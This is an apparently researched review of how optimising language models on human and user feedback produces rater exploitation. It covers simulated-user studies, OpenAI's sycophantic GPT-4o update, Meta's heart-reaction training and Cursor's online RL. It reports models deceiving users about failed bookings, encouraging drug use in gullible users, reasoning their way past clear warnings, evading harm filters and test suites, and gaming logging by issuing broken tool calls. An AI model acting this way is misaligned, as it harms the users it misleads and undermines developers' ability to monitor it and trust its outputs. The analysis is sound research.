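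The argument about limited time has some force. A person with three minutes can read about a fifth of a typical passage, so a realistic rater would miss many false claims. But that person can still search the text for a quotation, as some of the evaluators in this study did, and a reward model without the text can't. Limited rater time is also a reason to weaken the reward, but not to hide most of the story from the policy, the model that has to answer the question. On most questions, that restriction made it nearly impossible for the policy to improve honestly, which is normally an alternative to becoming more persuasive.

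The dispute about intention matters less than how often ordinary RLHF leads to the same outcome, since nobody accuses Wen and colleagues of training a model to deceive. We can't estimate that frequency from a model organism with these restrictions.

### The evidence in each setting

None of the faults affects the human measurements. In all three settings, evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they could read the full passage or run the program. The experiment therefore still shows that optimising a flawed automatic reward can mislead people who never took part in training.

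Little else in the original result holds up for the setting with the general reading reward. A repaired version of that setting gave the opposite result for accuracy, and the missing stories probably explain much of the size of the original effect. The task-specific setting has the same main faults, and nobody has repaired it. It showed the largest increase in evaluator error, but its reward model learned from human verdicts without seeing the text they were based on. Both settings are best read as cases in which neither the policy nor the reward could distinguish true answers from false ones.

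The programming experiment withstands criticism best. Checking two of about 34 tests plausibly imitates a hurried reviewer, the policy could see the complete problem about two-thirds of the time, and the reward had no prediction error. However, rater error alone does not explain one feature of the result.

Correct programs also pass the two simplest tests, so they received the same reward as convincingly wrong ones. According to the tilting formula, the ratio between the two on any given problem should therefore stay constant while plainly wrong programs disappear. Suppose 35 per cent of programs were correct at the start, 20 per cent passed only the two simplest tests and 45 per cent failed them. Perfect optimisation would raise the correct share to 64 per cent and the convincingly wrong share to 36 per cent. Evaluators would approve more wrong programs, but many more programs would also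 be correct.

In the experiment, it barely rose. Actual training differs from the formula because a single network learns from all the problems at once. On problems where the policy never finds a correct solution, only programs that happen to pass the easy tests earn a reward, and the habits it learns from them may replace sound attempts on other problems. The token limit could have a similar effect by cutting off long, complete solutions.

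The comparison run trained on true correctness did improve at programming. If it used the same token limits, those limits can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of reward must have made a large difference. A rerun with longer limits and new human evaluators would settle much of the dispute, and it would take only modest resources because the reward can be computed without a reward model.

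### Later experiments on persuasion and misleading answers

A later experiment with far more participants tested whether preference training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the United States state their position on ten political issues before and after reading a text about each. Some read a neutral text, and others read arguments adapted to their profile, written by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

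The three versions came from successive stages of training. The first was trained on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive. The second was also trained to imitate persuasive arguments. The third was further trained with a variant of DPO, a preference optimisation method, on pairs of arguments for the same claim where one had shifted human readers' opinions clearly more than the other.

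After imitating persuasive arguments, the model shifted readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the first version did. Preference optimisation added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Because the preferences recorded what had changed people's minds, this is some evidence that preference training doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

The study is a weak test of rater exploitation, though. Training used a fixed set of pairs drawn from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn. Nobody labelled the model's own outputs. GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral text, which raises some doubt about how sensitive the measurement was. Questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation have no established correct answer, so the study measures changed opinions and cannot count mistakes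 that people failed to notice.

Other human studies show that people can be misled, or can like what misleads them, but do not isolate the effect of training. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told models to steer people towards either the right or the wrong answer in a quiz, and models arguing for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy. This shows that models can mislead people, an ability that training could draw on, but these models did so because the prompt told them to.

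*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Participants preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them, even though the validation changed how they judged their own responsibility and how willing they were to repair a conflict. These results support the assumption that raters reward agreement, but the study did not compare the same model before and after RLHF.

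Two further studies do compare models before and after training, but they measure what the models write rather than what people believe. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses with a top rating rose to over 80 per cent after RLHF. On a benchmark about selling products, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, the increases were smaller, between about 4 and 10 per cent.

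Ordinary released models also invent evidence, as happened in the reading task. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent in models without post-training to 56.7 per cent in models with it. Asking for sources greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but asking for a longer answer without sources did not have the same effect.

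Naboulsi also trained a small preference model on superficial features of citations, such as how many there were, without any information on whether they existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86 per cent of the time, mostly because they cited more. A rater who counts references without looking them up would presumably do the same. But post-training includes supervised examples as well as preference training, and the models may instead have learned to supply whatever a user requests. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was strongest, such as on questions with no real source to cite, but it did not. The answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the fabrication changed too.

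## Training on simulated users who rate every new version

The experiment by Wen and colleagues covered one round. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models over several rounds, collecting new ratings of the latest version in each. Their raters were language models playing chatbot users. The researchers designed some of these users to reward harmful answers, so the study tests how repeated training on exploitable feedback affects a model, but it can't show how common such feedback is.

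### One round of the loop

The main runs started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model held thousands of conversations, each starting from a situation that had not come up before in that run.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest.
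4. They updated the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and took the new version into the next round.

Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The reported results come from the version with the highest ratings, which a developer tracking user satisfaction would probably choose.

This arrangement has no reward model, so any gap between the ratings and true quality is rater error.

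The labels are relative, so a sixteenth of the conversations in a round get a thumbs-up even if all of them are harmless. If the users like validation, these will tend to be the slightly more validating ones, and the next round starts from a model that has moved a little in that direction. A model can reach harmful answers this way even if it almost never gave them at the start. Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations because the simulated users were very bad at giving an occasional thumbs-up when asked for one directly.

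### Four settings

The researchers built four settings with 28 variants in total and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations. The ratings below are averages from the simulated users.

| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the model learned | Rating before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | Hearing of no errors | To hide failed bookings | 2.91 → 8.28 |
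| Action advice | A conversation that went well after they took a risk | To make the risk sound acceptable | 8.35 → 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agreement with their ideology | To agree with extreme views | 6.76 → 9.62 |

In therapy talk, simulated users describe a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent anger and say they are tempted to give in. One user, a chef who has survived an overdose, considers taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called this a great idea. It had learned to encourage such habits and leave out their negative consequences.

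In booking assistance, the model tries to book a flight, hotel, table or event, and the booking tool always fails. The user cannot see the failure, much like the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues analysed. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it continued without acknowledging the failure, or suggested that the user might not enjoy the trip anyway.

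In the action advice simulation, users are undecided about doing something risky. A transplant patient, for example, asks about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. If users go ahead, the simulation gives them a pleasant experience, and they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to play down the dangers, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The average rating rose by little more than a point because it was already high, so the increase is a poor measure of how much the advice changed.

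The political users ask questions that reveal their own leanings. The model often agreed with them before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme users. When a user asked whether political change sometimes requires violence, the model said yes and cited Stalin as an example.

The starting model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. Llama also developed them when trained with a simpler method, which was only to imitate the best conversations, although it learned more slowly and less reliably.

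Some of the habits carried over to settings a model had not trained on. The model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to booking assistance, where its ratings averaged 7.68.

### When two per cent of users are exploitable

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that supported the harmful habit, and the others to answers that discouraged it. Each user came with a short profile, standing in for the notes a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

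Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers wrote two profiles of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife, which differed only in whether his character traits made him independent or gullible. The trained model praised the independent owner for facing his anger and offered to explore its causes, but advised the gullible one to shout more.

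The ratings show why the model had to tell the groups apart. Training on gameable users alone raised their average rating from 4.30 to 8.61. The same trained model earned only 1.42 from the other users, who had given the starting model 6.79. Validation therefore gains about 4.31 points with a gameable user and costs about 5.37 with anyone else. On these figures, it raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is gameable exceeds

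5.37 / (4.31 + 5.37) ≈ 55 per cent.

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue must be about 61 times as common among them as among the rest to push the chance that high. The profiles in the main experiment contained clues this strong because the researchers had given Claude opposite instructions for the two groups. Real users are probably harder to tell apart, although a chatbot with a memory of months of conversation has much more evidence.

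Williams and colleagues tried other clues in runs where half the users were gameable. The model learned to target users whose profiles mentioned red things and not those whose profiles mentioned blue things, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles. Describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. When the only clues were subtle differences in the opening message, the model separated the groups poorly after one message but better after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how users replied and often misidentified them, giving harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

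In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris when less than 5 per cent of its training text is about the city. In their experiments, changing the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated them. In a service with a hundred million users, even a very small minority could supply plenty of examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports a related weakness, in which a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users leads a model to repeat false claims.

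Selecting extreme conversations may also have increased the minority's influence. If the top sixteenth comes from all users together, as in the paper's pseudocode, only 6.25 per cent of conversations get a thumbs-up. Gameable users, at 2 per cent of the total, could then supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up buttons might have a similar effect if the people most eager for validation press them most often.

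### Why the averages look good

With 2 per cent of users gameable, training raised the gameable users' average rating from 4.30 to 6.50 and everyone else's from 6.79 to 7.14. The average over all users rose from 6.74 to 7.13. About a ninth of that rise came from the gameable users, so a developer would see a modest improvement that came mostly from users who were getting reasonable advice.

Measuring harm directly is of limited help. If the model gives a harmful answer to every gameable user and to nobody else, the overall rate of harm is 2 per cent, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answers. A reviewer who sees one or two could easily take them for isolated failures. The pattern becomes obvious only when someone compares the answers given to different kinds of user.

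Standard tests can also miss rater exploitation. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, in which higher scores are worse. The first sycophancy test measured whether a user's hints change the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measured whether the model's comments on a piece of work become kinder when the user says they like the work. The toxicity test measured how often the model completes a sentence with toxic text.

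| Version of the model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
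| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some of the problems. Two scores rose by half when all the therapy users were gameable, and the political model's answers also became more sycophantic. But the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored as slightly safer than the original, and the model that lied about bookings scored the same as the original.

The test prompts contained no user profiles, so they would not set off the targeted behaviour. In a reply under the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the traits of a gameable user to the prompts would produce much worse scores. A smaller check supports this. A model trained on a mixture of users advised against methamphetamine when the prompt had no profile, but recommended it once the researchers added two traits of a gameable user. A developer who knew which traits mattered could test for them, but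 in a real product nobody would have listed them in advance.

### Added safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round. They used two public datasets in which people compared responses for harmlessness, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmful behaviour fell slightly in some settings but remained common, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples.

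The same safety data greatly improved the test scores, as the table shows for therapy talk. The safety examples are much more like the test questions than like a conversation with a user who wants permission to relapse. The model could therefore learn from both the safety examples and the simulated users' ratings without much conflict, behaving well on the tests but still badly with such users. A developer who relied on the tests would then have more confidence in a model that was about as harmful as before.

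### Judges that filter the training data

In the other approach, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere, and it failed in two ways.

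In therapy talk and political questions, the judge rejected most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. The blog post attributes this to extrapolation. Among the conversations that passed the filter, mildly indulgent ones earned higher ratings than firm ones, and training reinforced that difference until the model became far more indulgent than any of its positive examples. In therapy talk, the judge was eventually rejecting close to 100 per cent of conversations.

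The relative labels probably contributed, because the best-rated of the remaining conversations got a thumbs-up no matter how few remained. A real developer would notice if a filter began to reject nearly everything, and could use the same judge to block harmful answers before they reached users. So this failure is serious for training but fairly easy to detect.

The failure in booking assistance would be harder to detect. The judge could see the failed booking attempts, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but had wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter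 film first, without mentioning the failure. The judge often let such answers through, and the simulated users still rated them well.

A user who goes to the festival discovers the false confirmation on arriving without a ticket, but a user who has lost interest in going may never find out. As long as the ratings reward hiding the error, removing one way of hiding it leaves the model with a reason to find another. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole in a talk about *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*.

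### Distorted written reasoning

A developer might hope to find signs of manipulation in the reasoning that many models can write out before they answer. Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a therapy model trained with simulated users, 10 per cent of whom were gameable. Training had never involved written reasoning, so any change in it was a side effect.

With gameable users, the model almost always claimed that its harmful advice was for the user's own good. The researchers tried to rule out this justification by writing in a user's profile that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. In most of the 20 answers they sampled, the model decided the doctors were wrong. In at least one, it misread the profile and reasoned that the user would die without the drug. Only one of the 20 advised against taking it, and this was the only case in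 the whole analysis where written reasoning led the model away from harmful advice.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because people also construct justifications for what they already want to do. A monitor that looked for stated bad intentions would catch few such cases, because the model rarely stated any. But the evidence is a set of selected examples rather than a measured rate. The researchers also used a prompt with repeated requests for the model to explain its motives, since its reasoning was otherwise vague. Such explanations may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and writing them can change the answer. In booking assistance, for example, the trained model stopped inventing booking details when it reasoned first, although it still didn't mention the error.

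### How realistic the users were

The simulated users rated responses as their prompts instructed. For a gameable user with a spending problem, the rating model's prompt described someone who wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The therapy prompts also described users as hating any refusal to engage, which penalised refusal, one of the safest responses available to the starting model. Real people who want validation may sometimes appreciate frank advice, and their ratings would then reward indulgence less consistently.

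Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in action advice always led to a good experience. The booking model was also told that users would not know about an error unless the model mentioned it, although the error messages typically included a warning against misleading the user. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so they ended before a user could arrive at the restaurant and find that they had no table.

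Most of the harm measurements depend on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that served as the filter. It answered more specific questions when measuring harm, but it may still have missed some of the harm it missed as a filter. It also tended not to count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had evidence that the user was gullible.

The researchers reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that, given the targeting result, it matters less whether the average simulated user is realistic, since a small minority is enough. Some people plausibly do reward validation, judge an answer before its consequences are known or cannot see what the chatbot did. But the researchers' argument holds only if that minority is also recognisable and fairly consistent, which the simulation guaranteed.

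Williams and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. The later reanalysis weakens that support, at least for the two reading tasks. Williams and colleagues also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, unless the annotators converse with it themselves.

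The study also lacks a comparison with training on a fixed set of ratings, so although the harm clearly grew from round to round, we can't tell how much of it depended on the ratings being fresh.

### Later simulations

*PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were highly sycophantic towards the model from their first reply and became more so, while real users' sycophancy rose only gently. The simulated users also kept seeking a close relationship with the model however it responded, whereas real users and models influenced each other. These results concern what users write rather than how they rate answers, and the conversations in Williams and colleagues' study were too short for users to change much. Still, the results suggest that a language model playing a user may be easier to please than a person, which would exaggerate the rewards for flattery.

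El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment also emerges when language models compete for audiences. Such competition doesn't require a user who wants harmful advice.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an experiment with much more harmless users. A frozen 8-billion-parameter model plays encouraging people who praise a real feature of each answer, such as its clarity, and accept refusals without objection. The trained model updates continuously on this feedback. As its title indicates, the paper claims more broadly that misalignment can build up gradually when a model repeatedly learns from itself, even if nothing in the process is harmful. If that happens with these users, repeated self-training would be a more likely cause than rater exploitation, because praise for every answer does not favor harmful ones.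 Better raters might then not prevent the misalignment.

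## Live user feedback in commercial products

Three companies have described training commercial models on their customers' reactions. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT, Meta used heart reactions from its chatbot Meta AI, and Cursor used the behaviour of programmers working with its coding model. In each case the model learned a habit the company did not want. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, which chose what to publish, although journalists have also interviewed employees about the OpenAI case.

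### Judgement, logging and the reward formula

A customer forms an opinion of a model's response and then does something visible, such as pressing a button or deleting some code. The product logs part of what happened, and a formula turns the log into a reward used to train the model. The model can exploit the customer's judgement, the logging or the formula.

Suppose an assistant gives a user the short leap-year program. A user who tries it on 2024 and presses thumbs-up has misjudged it, which is rater error. If the product discards every session in which a program crashes, this logging fault prevents crashing programs from ever getting a bad rating, even though users may be furious. If the company counts every further message as a sign of interest, a user who writes back to complain about the year 1900 raises the program's reward. That user judged the program correctly, and the fault is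 in the reward formula.

The earlier breakdown of a score assumed that the system records what raters think. Without that assumption, it needs another term:

r = R* + b + m + e.

Here m is measurement error, the gap between users' average judgement of a response and the reward that the logging code and the formula assign to it. The last term, e, is now the reward model's error in predicting this recorded reward, and it is zero if there is no reward model. More careful users would reduce b but not m. A company can often correct m without its users' help, because it wrote both the logging code and the formula.

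### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the training. The company combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not say how much weight the ratings had, or whether a reward model predicted them.

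The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It told one user that a joke plan for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

OpenAI believes that the changes had looked beneficial one by one but together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it three points above. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by

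3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1,

which is positive only when w is above one quarter. Now let w start at 0.1, and suppose that each of two changes raises it by 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. At optimisation strength t = 10, training would cut the ratio of flattering to candid answers to about a seventh of its starting value. With both changes, the same training would make the ratio about seven times as large.

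OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations generally looked good, but the ones it used to approve releases did not measure sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model before release also liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that this version stood out among several candidates because users liked its answers better and were more likely to return every day.

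The user trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the reward. If users overrate flattery when their ratings train the model, they will probably overrate it in a trial too.

Before launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests.

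The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI probably reacted so fast because the flattery was blatant and its most vocal users mocked it in public. Milder sycophancy lasted longer. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version had improved at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default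 until August, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it.

The March version is also evidence that the new thumbs signal was not the only cause, since OpenAI says it added that signal in April. The company says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account compares the same update with and without the signal, so the size of its effect is unknown.

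OpenAI adds that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model used similar information to identify the few users who would reward harmful validation. Nothing published about GPT-4o shows such targeting, but it would barely change an average over all users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to their symptoms.

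Users apparently still liked validation after the episode. Some found GPT-5 colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by year's end.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta's experiment provides more evidence about cause and effect, because the company trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight user reactions had. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart.

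One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that the hearted replies brought people back, since people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often.

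Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million past replies to predict which ones would earn a heart from users. They then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter policy. The other two rewards came from a helpfulness model and a safety model, both fitted to annotators' judgements. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version of the policy then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

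| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness figures are average scores from the reward model on a fixed set of prompts. Han and colleagues describe the declines as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 points between the first and last versions is a better guide. It suggests a real but modest loss, since a gap of that size between two single answers would mean that raters prefer the more helpful one about 56 per cent of the time.

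The 28 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 37 per cent, and the interval for the smaller weight is under 1 to 19 per cent. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user may send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

With the larger weight, the model began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The trained model said goodbye to a user who had only greeted it, and answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues give "Bye! Sending Love!" as an example. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the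 first version.

The farewells, though the most visible change, can't explain much of the rise in hearts. The version with the larger weight produced about 2,080 more replies with "bye" per 100,000 than the version without hearts. If each of these was twice as likely as an ordinary reply to earn a heart, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

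It is hard to say whether the cheerfulness was an improvement. Tone is part of quality in casual conversation, and a lonely user may need a kinder reply. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Training on heart reactions alone would have done little to make a model accurate or to make it refuse dangerous requests.

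Users who sent a heart after a goodbye may have been sensibly thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, so the farewells do not show that users misjudged anything. The training data credited the heart to the last message alone, which is a fault in the formula. The repeated goodbyes in reply to meaningless messages probably came from the predictor, because real users are unlikely to have rewarded them.

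Before this experiment, the predictor had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier models, none trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores, alongside other checks, to help decide which models to release. The model with the most farewells would have ranked first on their score for hearts.

The researchers discovered the habit by reading responses, though they do not say how long that took, and they warn that manual inspection does not scale. Their remedy was to try several weights and keep the one on hearts low. They report no visible reward hacking at the smaller weight because they saw no repetitive goodbyes, but "bye" was still almost three times as common there as without the heart signal. They also propose counting a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is high, so that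 a farewell would be rewarded only where it makes sense.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its first system of this kind trained Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

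0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best to stay silent when p is below 25 per cent. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and other factors.

Cursor computes this reward directly from the programmer's choice, without a reward model. Because the training method needs samples from the current policy, Cursor released a new version to users and collected their reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Together, these figures imply about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate does not measure whether the accepted code was any better, since programmers usually accept a suggestion before running it.

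In 2026 Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. If the new version shows no significant decline on Cursor's own tests, the company releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

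In trials with users, the company reported a 2.28 per cent increase in edits that stayed in the codebase, 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and a 10.3 per cent reduction in waiting time. It gave no margins of error. An edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence of quality than a quick thumbs-up, because a programmer who finds a fault in an edit will usually remove it. But Composer received its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon for most programmers to discover a mistake in how the code handles the year 2100.

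Composer also learned to exploit the training system. It often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them.

This can happen without any planning by the model. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and valid attempts at some task fail 80 per cent of the time. The average reward for a valid attempt is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Broken calls are discarded, so they cause no update. Since the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls gain the probability that valid attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

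In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", so the model had no reason to stop asking. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

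Composer's incentive to ask questions was much like the incentive to stay silent that Cursor had deliberately given Tab. Both systems received no reward for holding back and a negative reward for a bad edit. An autocomplete model that stays silent when unsure barely inconveniences the programmer, but a needless question takes up the programmer's time, and Composer's reward apparently did not account for that. Suppose an accepted edit earns +1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0. A model whose edits succeed 40 per cent of the time averages −0.2 by editing, so it asks. If a needless question earned −0.4, the same model would do better to edit. Cursor has not published its actual correction, which may work differently.

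Neither exploit depended on a mistake in anyone's judgement. A programmer would presumably have been annoyed by a broken tool call, but Cursor removed the example before that reaction could count, so the fault was in the logging. For the needless questions, the data were accurate but the reward formula scored them wrongly. Jackson and colleagues similarly distinguish data collection, its conversion into a signal and the reward logic as points that a model can exploit. They regard each exploit as, in effect, a bug report. They do not say how long either exploit lasted before Cursor noticed it. With a five-hour cycle, a fault that lasts a week could affect more than 30 successive versions.

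This account mentions no misled programmers, but that does not show that Composer never misled one. A sudden fall in editing is easy to see on a chart. But if Composer had instead learned to write code that looks right and fails months later, the share of edits that stay in the codebase might have gone up.

Live feedback is also only part of Composer's training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a simulation of the editor. The model developed unwanted habits there too, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports more elaborate tricks in artificial tasks where the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted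 function signature. No user rated these attempts, so a model can exploit its reward without live feedback.

### Why none of the three is a pure test

A pure test of rater exploitation would use fresh human ratings as the only reward and have someone other than the raters measure true quality. OpenAI and Meta both mixed user reactions with other rewards. This probably limited the harm, since OpenAI credits its primary signal with restraining sycophancy and Meta relied on its safety reward to offset users' dislike of refusals. It also makes it hard to tell how much user reactions alone would have changed either model.

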